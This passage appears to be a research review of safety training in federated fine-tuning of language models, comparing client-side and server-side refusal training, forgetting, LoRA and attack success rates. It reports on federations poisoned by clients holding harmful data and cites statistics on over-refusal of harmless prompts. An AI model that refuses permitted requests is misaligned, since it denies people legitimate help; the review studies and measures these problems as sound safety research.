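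So part of the safety tax is over-refusal and the rest is loss of ability, and the two need different remedies. If a model refuses a nurse's harmless question about drug doses, harmless examples in the safety data may fix it, even if they have nothing to do with medicine. If it has forgotten the doses, it needs medical data. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats conflict between gradients as one of several causes of the tax. Badly calibrated refusals, the choice of data, the settings of the training algorithm and the sensitivity of the tests can also contribute.

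### Does LoRA protect what the clients taught?

Federations usually train LoRA adapters, and in Mou and colleagues' experiments LoRA nearly eliminated the tax while still making the models much safer. On one benchmark, attempts to get around Llama's refusals succeeded 18.3% of the time before training and 0.45% afterwards. Mou and colleagues also added safety data in three successive steps, as a server might between rounds. Llama's knowledge score fell from 54.5 to 53.7, and Qwen's from 70.4 to 69.8. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that reasoning models trained on refusals with LoRA stayed close to their original reasoning performance, and that even adapters with $r = 1$, the smallest possible, were enough.

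After training with LoRA, a model's safety should be measured along with its reasoning, because a model that learned nothing would also keep its reasoning score. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the original short refusals with a memory-saving form of LoRA, its reasoning score was practically unchanged at 58.0, but its share of safe responses also stayed at 38.3%. With rewritten data, the same method produced 98.7% safe responses and a reasoning score of 59.2, so a model can become safer without losing its reasoning ability.

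All these results concern abilities stored in the original weights, which LoRA freezes. Mou and colleagues' explanation, that an adapter's changes lie mostly in directions the original weights do not use, depends on this. In a federation, the adapter holds what the clients taught the model. If the server then trains the same adapter on safety data, it changes the weights that hold the clients' contribution, and freezing the original weights does not protect that contribution.

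Zhao and colleagues' experiment suggests that this matters, because their model lost 7 to 9 points on a skill it had just learned even though they used LoRA by default. The server might avoid the problem by merging the clients' adapter into the frozen weights and training a new one for safety. It would then be in much the same position as the researchers who trained LoRA adapters on top of finished reasoning models.

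### Does the effect hold in current models?

The newest measurements still show a safety tax, but mostly a small one. In November 2026, Sun, Liu and colleagues compared several methods of safety training on reasoning models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights. Earlier methods changed the average score on tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge by between +0.1 and −9.0 points. Two standard reinforcement-learning methods, with safety as the only reward, lowered it by between 0.9 and 3.8 points. The researchers' own method, which also trains on reasoning data, lowered the knowledge score of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, from 86.6 to 85.3.

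These are still models from 2025, and none of the experiments retrained the strongest models of late 2026. The size of the safety tax seems to depend more on how the model is trained than on how new it is. Training all weights instead of using LoRA, on the same model and data, changes the results far more than using a large model instead of a small one. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise finds that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, but not assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

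### Is "catastrophic" the right word?

Researchers use the term for losses of very different sizes. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines catastrophic forgetting as the fall in a model's average score on general tests:

$$F(\pi_\theta) = C(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - C(\pi_\theta)$$

where $C$ is the average score, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before alignment and $\pi_\theta$ is the model after it. On this definition, even the 1.3 points that DeepSeek-R1 lost would count.

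*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term more strictly, only for cases where the fine-tuned model completely fails at something the base model can do. If careful prompting or a few worked examples bring the ability back, the guide calls the loss an alignment tax, because the model still has the knowledge. Llama's 9.3 on MMLU might be that kind of loss, but Mou and colleagues do not report trying to recover the score.

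By the stricter standard, the forgetting that Zhao and colleagues measured was partial rather than catastrophic, because the model kept about three quarters of what it had learned. The loss could still be serious for the clients. The model's shortfall from a perfect F1 grew by 36% to 47%, and a hospital that joined a federation to get better answers would notice that. "Catastrophic" better describes the case where training all weights on short refusals erased everything that reasoning training had added, but federations seldom train all weights.

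The forgetting argument therefore holds in a weaker form. If the server trains the clients' adapter on safety data alone, the adapter will probably lose some of what it learned from the clients, perhaps a fifth to a quarter if Zhao and colleagues' result carries over. That estimate comes from one model, one reading test and data that were half unsafe. The loss might well be smaller with honest clients, because there would be less harm to undo, but none of these experiments measured it in a federation.

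## How is safety training done on the clients, and what limits it?

Unlike the server, a client has the data that the model should learn from and remember, so it can train the model on that data and safety data together. In a test with ten similar clients, this made a model much safer without making it less helpful. The method is limited when clients differ in their data or computing power.

### The recipe, step by step

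Local safety training changes only the data in an ordinary federated round:

1. Before the first round, each client adds safety examples to its dataset. They can come from a public collection, so the clients need not write any.
2. In each round, the client receives the shared adapter and shuffles the two kinds of example together. With 3% safety data and batches of 16, there is on average one safety example for every two batches.
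3. It trains and uploads one adapter as usual, which therefore reflects both kinds of example.

If safety data make up a share $s$ of the client's examples, its average loss is

$$L = (1-s)\,L_{\text{client}} + s\,L_{\text{safety}}$$

If a change improves refusals but harms the client's own tasks, it raises the first term of the loss, which measures performance on those tasks, and later training steps correct it. A server with only safety data lacks this term.

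In the example with two weights, federated training ended at (1, 0). Safety training alone then moved the model to (0.5, −0.5) and raised the client loss from 0 to 0.125. If the client instead continues training from (1, 0) on a mixture with $s = 0.03$, the client loss raises $w_1$ whenever it drops below 1 but does not stop $w_2$ from falling. Training ends at (1, −1), where both losses are 0. Throughout, $w_1$ stays above 0.97, so the client loss stays below 0.0005.

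Joint training is slower than training on safety data alone. With a step size of 0.1, training on safety alone halves $w_1 + w_2$ in about 3 steps, while the mixture needs about 230. The ratio is particular to this example, but it illustrates why a small share of safety data may need a long training run. If no weights suit both the client's tasks and the safety data, joint training can only reach a compromise, which strongly favors the client's tasks.

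### The baseline with honest clients

Al Mamun and colleagues mainly study dishonest clients, but they first trained a federation of ten honest ones. Each client had 500 examples, of which 15 were safety data and the rest came from Alpaca. All ten clients trained LoRA adapters for Llama2-7B in each of the 30 rounds.

| Clients' training data | MD-Judge | MT-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 38.5 | 4.24 |
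| 3% safety data | 95 | 4.23 |

On 200 test prompts, these safety scores correspond to 77 and 190 safe responses. Neither chance nor classifier errors could plausibly explain such a large gap. The difference in MT-1 is negligible. MT-1 is a better test of forgetting here than in most federations, because Alpaca consists of general instructions and MT-1 measures general helpfulness.

The experiment used only one model, and its clients were very similar. Al Mamun and colleagues call the data non-IID because the clients hold different examples, but they also say the mix of instruction types was similar across clients. Data from a hospital and a bank would differ much more. The server did no safety training, so the result cannot show that the local design forgets less than the global one.

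The experiment probably doesn't show that local training preserves existing safety either, because the pre-trained Llama2-7B that the clients started from may never have had any. The paper mentions an "aligned" Llama2-7B, but in a different experiment. The score of 38.5 also fits a model that never learned to refuse. When Qi and colleagues trained the chat version on Alpaca, 16.1% of its answers got the worst rating for harm, whereas 61.5% of the answers in this federation were unsafe. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two measures differ and the federated training was much longer. Still, the 38.5 most likely reflects missing safety training. If so, the rise to 95 shows that clients can teach a model to refuse when it hadn't learned to before.

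### Where does the 3% come from?

Al Mamun and colleagues took the figure from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), a study of training by a single party. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues used LoRA to train LLaMA and Falcon models on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. When trained without safety examples, LLaMA-7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 100 safety examples reduced harm, and adding 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially.

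Those amounts are 2.5% and 5% of the ordinary data, so 3% is a convenient choice within a range that worked, but it wasn't shown to be the best. General ability hardly changed. Even with 2,000 safety examples, scores fell only from 77.2 to 77.1 on BoolQ, a reading test, and from 79.7 to 79.3 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

Over-refusal limits how many safety examples can be used in training. Bianchi and colleagues gave the models 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, a set of requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples was needlessly cautious on more than half of the prompts. The general benchmarks did not detect this, and MT-1 might well miss it too. A federation therefore needs a separate test for over-refusal, which the two scores that Al Mamun and colleagues report for their honest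 clients do not provide.

The form of the safety data also matters. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained on safety examples written as harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on examples written as instructions. A client whose users mostly give commands should not rely on safety examples that are all questions.

A 3% share of safety examples may not have the same effect in a federation. For Bianchi and colleagues, it would be 600 examples, each used four times in training. In the federation, it is 15 examples per client, or at most 150 in all, and each client trained on its 15 examples 300 times. Perhaps the repetition made up for the small number. But 15 examples cannot cover many kinds of harm in any depth, and so much repetition might cause over-refusal at a lower share than in the original experiment.

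### Which safety examples work best?

If a client has room for only 15 safety examples, it makes sense to choose them well. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) studied how to choose safety examples when a single party trains Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples. They drew their safety data from the same public set of 2,483 pairs that Al Mamun and colleagues used.

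A classifier sorted the request-response pairs by whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused it. Some pairs were poorly suited to safety training. In one, the response to a request for research on the laws about store robberies in Kentucky is a warning that robbery is illegal. A client that draws at random from this set may therefore train its model to refuse harmless requests.

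Pham and colleagues added 50 examples of one type at a time and found that refusals of harmful requests worked best. They then compared random examples with a set of only these refusals, drawn equally from each category of harm. The table shows the percentage of difficult harmful prompts from SALAD-Bench that led to an unsafe response, which was about 58% without safety data.

| Safety examples added | Random | Refusals from all categories |
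|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| 150 | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| 250 | 14.4 | 11.9 |
| 500 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

Selected examples did better than random ones at every size, but the stated margins of error overlap at every size except 150. The amount of data made a bigger difference, since 250 random examples did better than 150 selected ones. But over-refusal also rose with the amount of data, which is the main reason to choose examples carefully instead of adding more. The paper's abstract reports a 41% reduction in harmfulness from 0.05% extra data, but the 0.05% appears to be an error, since that reduction matches a result with 100 added examples, which is 0.5%.

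The starting model mattered too. After training with 50 random safety examples, Llama 3 scored 2.09 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, and its instruction-tuned version scored 1.28. Selecting the examples lowered these scores only to 2.00 and 1.14. A federation would probably gain more by starting with a safety-trained model than by selecting better safety examples.

Pham and colleagues did not test their method in federated training, but it would be easy to use there. It needs only the public safety data, so the data can be sorted once, before training begins, and each client can receive a different balanced selection. Together, the clients would then cover more of that data than if they all used the same 15 examples.

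### Can clients make safety data from their own?

Clients can also produce safety examples themselves. Zhu and colleagues built FedDetox for clients with unnoticed harmful data. The server first trains a small classifier, with 25 million weights, to imitate a safety classifier with eight billion. Each client then uses the small classifier to check its own prompts. When the classifier flags a prompt, the client makes a standard refusal the preferred response and the original response the dispreferred one. This turns an unsafe example into a safety example for the client's preference training, and the data stay on the device.

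Zhu and colleagues tried this with two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one safety-trained and one not. 40% of the clients' data was harmful. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from AdvBench that succeeded.

| Model | Before federation | Unfiltered data | FedDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safety training | 62.8 | 58.7 | 15.8 |
| With safety training | 10.8 | 30.8 | 14.0 |

Unlike the Llama2-7B baseline, this experiment separates teaching safety from preserving it. The clients taught the model without safety training to refuse most harmful requests, and preserved most of the safety-trained model's safety. When the clients only discarded the flagged examples, the safety-trained model ended at 25.6%, not far below the result for unfiltered data. This could be because the classifier missed some harmful examples, or because training on harmless data also erodes safety.

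FedDetox did not appear to increase over-refusal. On XSTest, the safety-trained model fully answered 94.4% of the harmless prompts after FedDetox, compared with 92.8% before federation. But FedDetox preserved truthfulness less well than refusals. The model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 46.9 to 38.9, compared with 45.8 when all the client data was harmless.

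### What changes when clients differ?

FedAvg's weights also apply to safety data, so their share in the whole federation is

$$\bar{s} = \sum_k p_k s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the share in client $k$'s data and $p_k$ is the client's weight. Take a hospital with 300 examples and a clinic with 100. If both use 3%, the overall share is 3%. If only the clinic does, it is 0.75%. A federation can thus have many clients that follow the recipe and still train on very little safety data, because the largest client does not.

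Clients may need different shares of safety data. Bach and colleagues found that tasks with short answers damaged refusals more than other tasks did, so a client that assigns diagnosis codes may need more safety data than one that writes letters. A client can test its own copy of the model on harmful prompts and adjust the share. But the final model is an average of the clients' copies, and a client cannot tell from its own copy how safe that average will be.

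Clients may also disagree about what the model should refuse. A poison control centre needs answers about lethal doses, while a school may want the model to refuse the same questions. If both train a single adapter, the model may have only the wording of a request to determine whether to answer. The centre's data should partly protect against over-refusal during its local training, but the school's updates, which train the model to refuse, are still averaged into the shared adapter.

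Mixing safety examples into a client's training data protects only what is in that client's data. A hospital trains on its own tasks and the safety examples, but on nothing from a bank in the same federation, so its copy of the model can lose what the shared model learned from the bank's data. Averaging with the bank's copy restores some of this, and the bank can train the model on its data again in the next round. Safety training on the clients therefore avoids the forgetting caused by training on safety alone, but it does not prevent all forgetting.

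### How much computing does it take?

Adding 15 safety examples for every 485 others makes training only about 3% longer, if training time is proportional to the number of examples. Most of the burden on clients comes from taking part in the federation at all.

*FedHFT* (2025), a method for clients with unequal resources, states that fine-tuning all of a large model's weights can take hundreds of gigabytes of memory. LoRA needs far less, but the client still has to hold the frozen model in memory. A model with seven billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes before training starts, which is more than many phones have. Hospitals and companies can buy suitable hardware, but a federation of phones has to use a smaller model.

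*FedMentor* (2025), a system for training on mental-health text, gives an idea of the time and data transfer needed to train small models. With three clients and two passes through the data per round, a round took 7.6 minutes for a model with 350 million weights and 11.4 minutes for one with 1.7 billion. The clients and server exchanged about 50 megabytes per round with the smaller model and about 173 with the larger. A hundred rounds with the larger model would take 19 hours, and 3% more data would add about 20 seconds to each round.

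If a client is too weak to train, the federation loses that client's ordinary data, but other clients can make up for the missing safety data by adding more of their own. For example, clients that hold a fifth of all the data could bring the overall share of safety data to 3% by making it 15% of what they train on. Their copies of the model might then refuse too many requests and diverge from other clients' copies, and it is uncertain whether averaging the copies would leave the right amount of caution.

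### An older case: federated adversarial training

Research on image recognition offers better measurements of what happens when different clients try to teach a model one protective behaviour. In adversarial training, a model learns from deliberately perturbed inputs so that small changes to an image no longer mislead it. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right]$$

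The inner step looks for the change $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that raises the loss most. The outer step then trains the model to classify the changed image correctly. In the federated version, each client does both steps on its own data. Most of this work dates from 2020 to 2023 and used models that are tiny by current standards, so it is out of date, but it shows where a client-side design can fail.

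*Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning* (Shah, Dube and colleagues, 2021) compared five clients with a single party that held all the data. The table shows robust accuracy, the percentage of perturbed images that the models classified correctly.

| Where the data were | Small photographs | Handwritten characters |
|---|---|---|
| All in one place | 42 | 72 |
| Five similar clients | 42 | 72 |
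| Five different clients | 36 | 58 |

Dividing the data among clients reduced robustness only when each client had mostly its own classes of image, not when the clients were similar. The Llama2-7B federation's score of 95 may therefore not hold for different clients, since its own clients were alike. For handwritten characters, accuracy on unperturbed images was 84% with both similar and different clients, so a test on those images alone would have missed the loss of robustness.

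Shah and colleagues also found that adversarial training needed about 800 rounds, compared with 300 for ordinary training. More local training per round gave faster progress at first but let the clients' models drift apart. With ten clients and 50 rounds, robust accuracy on handwritten characters was 48.4% when clients made five passes over their data per round and 42.5% when they made 20. Their method starts with many local passes and gradually reduces them. The clients of Al Mamun and colleagues made ten passes per round, which may be less safe when clients' data differ more.

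In *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary accuracy fell from 58.0% to 46.8%, and robust accuracy from 32.0% to 26.8%, when clients differed from one another instead of being similar. FedProx, which penalizes clients for drifting, recovered only about one percentage point of each.

*Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) traces part of the problem to the inner step, in which each client creates perturbed images with its own copy of the model. That copy already leans towards the client's data, so the images do too, and training on them pushes the copies further apart. The proposed remedy gives clients with a low loss on perturbed images more weight in the average. When the clients' data differed, it raised robust accuracy from 32.6% to 37.1% and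 ordinary accuracy from 58.1% to 63.4%.

*Federated Robustness Propagation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) also estimated that adversarial training takes 3 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary training, which is too much for many devices. In its method, only some clients do adversarial training, and their robustness is passed on to the rest through a few of the model's internal statistics. When 20% of clients did adversarial training, robust accuracy was about 56%, compared with 62% for the best method when all clients did it.

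*FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later reduced the memory requirement by dividing a large model into modules that clients train one after another. This cut memory use by 80% and made training up to 10.8 times faster, with almost the same accuracy as training the whole model at once. Using a smaller model instead lowered accuracy. On Caltech-256, a collection of photographs, a model that needed a fifth of the memory had an ordinary accuracy of 25.6%, compared with 46.6% for the large one.

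### Where the comparison with refusal training breaks down

Refusal training has no inner step. Its examples are fixed texts that do not depend on any client's copy of the model, so the cause that Zhu, Yao and colleagues identify is missing. If all clients use the same kind of safety examples, those examples should pull their copies in a similar direction. Luo, Zhu and colleagues tried to give clients common examples for image training in *Ensemble Federated Adversarial Training with Non-IID data* (2021). In their design, clients exchanged perturbed images that they had made from public data.

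The remedies may not carry over either. When Zhu, Yao and colleagues applied their weighting to ordinary federated training, accuracy fell. For refusals, giving more weight to clients with a low safety loss could favour those that refuse too much. The extra training is also a far smaller problem, at about 3% more instead of 3 to 10 times as much.

The drift caused by different client data and long local training does carry over from the image experiments to language models. However, those experiments give no estimate of its size for a language model that starts from shared, pre-trained weights and trains only an adapter. Finding out would require repeating the Llama2-7B experiment with clients from different fields, varying the number of local passes, and measuring refusals, over-refusal and performance on each client's own task.

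The comparison is closer again when clients make their own safety data. In FedDetox, a client creates refusals only from prompts it already holds, so one client may teach the model to refuse hate speech and another to refuse fraud, while a client with no flagged prompts teaches none. A small common set of safety examples would give every client at least some of the same training.

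## Can the server train for safety without erasing what the clients taught?

Ye and colleagues had the server train on ordinary instructions as well as safety data, whereas the forgetting argument assumes that it has only safety data. This usually made the model much safer and hardly changed its general helpfulness. The clearest loss of helpfulness came where the clients had taught the model the most.

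### Where the server's data comes from

After the last round, the server trains the averaged adapter on 1,000 examples, a mix of safety data and ordinary instructions. It takes 500 steps, half as many as the whole federation took in sequence.

Ye and colleagues compared three sources for the mixture. The server can draw both kinds of example from an existing dataset, have another language model write them (they used Mistral-7B-Instruct), or have the federated model write them, which requires no outside resources.

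The server creates both generated mixtures in the same way. It asks the model to write everyday questions, such as how to convert dollars to euros, and requests that a malicious user might make. The model answers the everyday questions as usual. For each harmful request, the server adds a reminder that the request is dangerous and asks the model for a safe response.

The first two columns below show results when three of the ten clients held harmful data from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset that includes unsafe responses. Each cell gives the MD-Judge score followed by MT-1.

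| Server's training data | LMSYS-Chat, three harmful clients | WildChat, three harmful clients | WildChat, all clients honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No server training | 25.96 / 4.14 | 12.31 / 4.54 | 43.27 / 4.75 |
| Existing dataset | 44.23 / 4.11 | 17.50 / 4.85 | 41.35 / 4.89 |
| Another model's output | 84.23 / 4.23 | 82.12 / 4.33 | 74.62 / 4.24 |
| The model's own output | 72.88 / 3.73 | 57.69 / 4.39 | 69.62 / 4.65 |

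Generated data more than made up for the harmful clients, raising the safety score above the 66.15 measured with LMSYS-Chat and only honest clients. The existing dataset helped much less, and not at all when every client was honest. Generated data may have done better because its harmful requests are short and direct, like the AdvBench prompts in the test. If so, the scores may overstate its benefit.

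### How much helpfulness did the model lose?

MT-1 is noisy. The paper gives 4.23 in one table and 4.14 in another for what appears to be the same run. Seven runs with LMSYS-Chat are a better guide, because they differ only in how the server combined the clients' updates. Across these runs, training on another model's output changed MT-1 by −0.28 to +0.25, averaging −0.01, and raised the average MD-Judge score from about 25 to 85.

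The results with WildChat are less reassuring. The same kind of server training lowered MT-1 by 0.21 in the run with BeaverTails, by 0.27 with a different set of harmful data, and by 0.51 when all clients were honest. Ye and colleagues say that server training did not sacrifice helpfulness in that last case. That is fair for training on the model's own output, which lowered MT-1 by 0.10, but not for training on the other model's output.

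Their results also show a pattern that they do not discuss. They report eight federations, including ones with 50 and 100 clients, that trained Llama2-7B with FedAvg before the server trained it on another model's output. MT-1 ranged from 3.86 to 4.75 before the server's training and from 4.11 to 4.34 afterwards. The server's data seem to have brought the model to roughly the same level of helpfulness wherever it started. The server's training therefore looks harmless if the clients have brought the model to about that level, but if they have brought it higher, some of the extra helpfulness is lost.

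The clients' training probably still contributed to the model's helpfulness. When Ye and colleagues trained the original Llama2-7B on the generated data alone, it was less helpful than a model trained on one client's data. They conclude that generated data cannot replace instruction tuning, though it works well when used afterward.

Using the model's own output preserved more of what honest WildChat clients had taught, perhaps because those clients had trained the model that produced the ordinary answers. With LMSYS-Chat and harmful clients, however, it lowered the score by 0.41 points. Training for too long may explain part of that drop, since MT-1 was highest after 400 steps, not 500, in all four federations with harmful clients. Safety improved clearly at every training length. In the WildChat federation with BeaverTails, the lowest MD-Judge score was 41.73, compared with 12.31 without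 server training.

These models are old. Server training also worked for Mistral-7B, where it lowered MT-1 from 5.15 to 5.04, but that model is also from 2023. Tao and colleagues later rebuilt the federation with Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but they compared ways of combining updates, not ways of training on the server.

### Did a client skill survive?

Ye and colleagues tested general helpfulness and one specialist skill, coding. Each honest client held 250 conversations from LMSYS-Chat and 250 programming examples. They measured coding skill with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

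| Federation | MD-Judge | HumanEval (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| All clients honest, no server training | 42.12 | 17.07 |
| Three harmful clients, no server training | 7.50 | 14.63 |
| Then server training on an existing dataset | 25.77 | 15.24 |
| Then server training on another model's output | 87.88 | 17.68 |

The model solved 24 problems before the server's training and 25 or 29 afterwards. A gain of five problems could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a loss. The server had requested questions about everyday life, not programming, so the proxy data apparently did not have to match the clients' data closely.

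This result covers only one skill, coding, in one federation, and the model was not good at it. The paper gives no HumanEval score for Llama2-7B before the federation, so it is unclear how much of the coding ability came from the clients and how much of their teaching there was to forget. Results could be quite different in a medical or legal federation, because everyday questions written by a general-purpose model would seldom cover what the clients know.

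### Does ordinary data prevent the forgetting?

Ye and colleagues never trained the server on safety data alone, so their experiment cannot show what the ordinary examples contributed. Mou and colleagues made that comparison for single-party training. They trained all weights of their three chat models once on safety data alone and once with 12,000 ordinary examples added from OpenOrca, a public collection. The last row for each model gives the success rate, in percent, of attempts to get around its refusals on the WildJailbreak benchmark.

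| Model | Test | Before | Safety data only | With ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge | 54.5 | 9.3 | 63.4 |
| | Mathematics | 45.8 | 32.6 | 42.0 |
| | Successful attempts | 18.3 | 0.05 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Knowledge | 70.4 | 67.2 | 68.8 |
| | Mathematics | 71.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| | Successful attempts | 40.1 | 0.05 | 16.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Knowledge | 56.8 | 6.3 | 55.5 |
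| | Mathematics | 10.0 | 0.4 | 14.4 |
| | Successful attempts | 56.7 | 0 | 29.4 |

Adding ordinary data prevented nearly all of the collapse in Llama and Mistral. It did little for Qwen's mathematics, so general data does not protect every skill. The models were also less safe than those trained on safety data alone, although the attack success rate on two other benchmarks stayed between about 2% and 5%.

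The server therefore has to choose how much ordinary data to use and what kind. Mou and colleagues varied the amount from 4,000 to 20,000 examples and found that more ordinary data preserved more ability but brought smaller gains in safety. Of three collections they tried, OpenOrca preserved the most ability and gave the smallest safety gain, while LIMA preserved the least ability and gave the largest gain.

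Ordinary data probably matters less when the server trains a fresh LoRA adapter than when it retrains the clients' own adapter. The fresh adapter kept nearly all of these abilities without any ordinary data.

These experiments suggest that forgetting depends more on whether ordinary examples are missing than on where the training happens. The forgetting argument still applies to knowledge found only in the clients' data, and to clients whose data are better than any the server can find or generate.

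### A federation with protection on both sides

*Toward Responsible Federated Large Language Models* (Noh and Baek, 2025) tested one safety measure on the clients and one on the server in the same federation. The 20 clients each had 1,000 examples, about 30% of them harmful, and trained Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct for 50 rounds.

The clients filtered out harmful examples before training, using a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, that the server had fine-tuned and sent to them. Without fine-tuning, the classifier caught 0.5% of the harmful examples. Afterwards it caught 73.7%, but 43% of the examples it flagged were acceptable. By those rates, a client with 1,000 examples, 300 of them harmful, would keep about 80 harmful examples and lose about 170 acceptable ones, so roughly 13% of its remaining data would still be harmful.

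On the server, Noh and Baek used constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own harmful answers according to written principles. At the end of every round, the server trained the shared model to give the revised answers, then trained it to prefer them to the originals, before sending it back to the clients.

The table gives results with FedAvg. AdvBench is the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered harmlessly, judged by whether the answer contained certain phrases. HHH is the percentage of questions on which it picked the better of two answers. MT-Bench is the usual ten-point score.

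| Training | AdvBench | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before federation | 99.6 | 60.0 | 6.8 |
| Federation only | 72.5 | 49.3 | 2.7 |
| With the client filter | 81.2 | 51.8 | 2.4 |
| With server training | 96.2 | 57.3 | 5.8 |
| With both | 96.3 | 63.7 | 6.1 |

Server training helped far more than the filter, and adding the filter to it mainly improved the HHH score. With SCAFFOLD, another federated training method, server training again beat the filter, 96.5% to 78.8% on AdvBench.

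Noh and Baek's experiment shows that server training can undo harm done by the federation, but not whether it spares useful knowledge. The server's data consisted of revised answers to provocative questions, apparently with no ordinary instructions, yet the model's MT-Bench score more than doubled. This also seems to contradict the forgetting argument, but the federation had made the model much less helpful, lowering its score from 6.8 to 2.7, so a server that erased what the clients had taught would also have raised the score. Noh and Baek did not test whether the model kept anything useful that the clients' data might have taught.

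It does give an idea of how long the server's training takes. A full pass through the server's data took 80 minutes on four A100 processors, which would have been too slow to repeat every round. Training for only 50 steps took 3.2 minutes per round, but over 50 rounds that still came to 160 minutes, compared with 140 for the federated training itself. In Ye and colleagues' design, the server trains only once.

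The filter removes harmful examples but doesn't teach the model to refuse, so it is not local safety training. No published experiment appears to run both local and global safety training in the same federation. Al Mamun and colleagues report a safety score of 95 for local training, but comparing it with the 74.62 from the honest WildChat federation would be misleading, because the clients' data and the test prompts were different. A fair comparison would use the same clients, safety data and prompts for both designs, and measure performance on the clients' own tasks.

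### Methods that limit forgetting

Researchers in continual learning, the study of how models learn one task after another, have developed several ways to reduce forgetting. The survey *Federated Continual Learning* (2025) sorts the methods for a federation's shared model into those that preserve the old model, those that learn from stored examples, and those that combine the two.

Replay is the simplest method based on examples. The server mixes ordinary examples into its safety training, as Ye and colleagues did. Dark experience replay also preserves the old model's behaviour. Before safety training, the server records the scores that the federated model gives to each possible next token on a set of prompts $B$. It then minimises

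$$L_{\text{safety}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}\, \lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\text{fed}}(x) \rVert^2$$

where $f_{\text{fed}}(x)$ are the recorded scores, $f_\theta(x)$ are the current ones, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to preserve them. This is attractive for a server because the federated model supplies the answers. The server needs only prompts, and it can record the scores for any prompts it likes. The answers then reflect what the clients taught, where those from another model would not.

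Elastic weight consolidation needs no stored examples during safety training. It penalises changes to each weight according to how important that weight is for the earlier task:

$$L_{\text{safety}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{fed}})^2$$

Here $\theta_i^{\text{fed}}$ is the value of weight $i$ after the last round, and $F_i$ measures how sensitive the earlier task's loss is to that weight. In the two-weight example, penalizing only changes to $w_1$ would have led the server to (1, −1), where both losses are 0.

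The server cannot easily find $F_i$ without the clients' data. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Adaptive Transformer Block Expansion in Federated Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that such estimates are inaccurate because each client holds only a fragment of the data. But $F_i$ is an average over examples, so each client could compute its own value on the final model, and the server could combine them as $F_i = \sum_k p_k F_i^{(k)}$. For an adapter, this would take one more upload of the usual size. The combined estimate would cover the data of every client except those that had left the federation.

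A fourth method, A-GEM, acts on the gradients. If a safety step would increase the loss on the earlier task, it removes the conflicting part:

$$g_{\text{safety}} \leftarrow g_{\text{safety}} - \frac{g_{\text{safety}}^{\top}\, g_{\text{client}}}{\lVert g_{\text{client}} \rVert^2}\; g_{\text{client}}$$

The clients' gradient changes as the model changes, so a server taking 500 steps would have to contact the clients up to 500 times to use the true gradient. In practice, it would have to estimate the gradient from proxy data.

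### How well do these methods work?

*Unforgotten Safety* compared these methods on the reverse problem, keeping a safety-trained model from forgetting how to refuse when it learns a user's task. The researchers trained LLaMA2-7B for safety, then used LoRA to train it on mathematics, sentiment or code. For the methods that use stored data, they kept safety examples equal to 5% of the task data. MagMax merges the weight changes from the two kinds of training by keeping the larger change for each weight. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, followed by the score on the new task.

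| Method | Mathematics | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |

The two methods that use stored examples did best, while the penalty on important weights was unreliable. The penalty barely protected refusals during mathematics training, and during code training it cut the new skill by more than half. This is a problem for a server, which lacks the stored examples that the better methods need.

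A-GEM did worse when 10% of the user's data was harmful, with between 6.8% and 16.6% of harmful requests succeeding. With dark experience replay, fewer than 6% succeeded. Dark experience replay also worked on other models with the same share of harmful data. After training on mathematics, 7.1% of harmful requests succeeded with Mistral-7B and 4.0% with Gemma-2B, compared with 83.7% and 78.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

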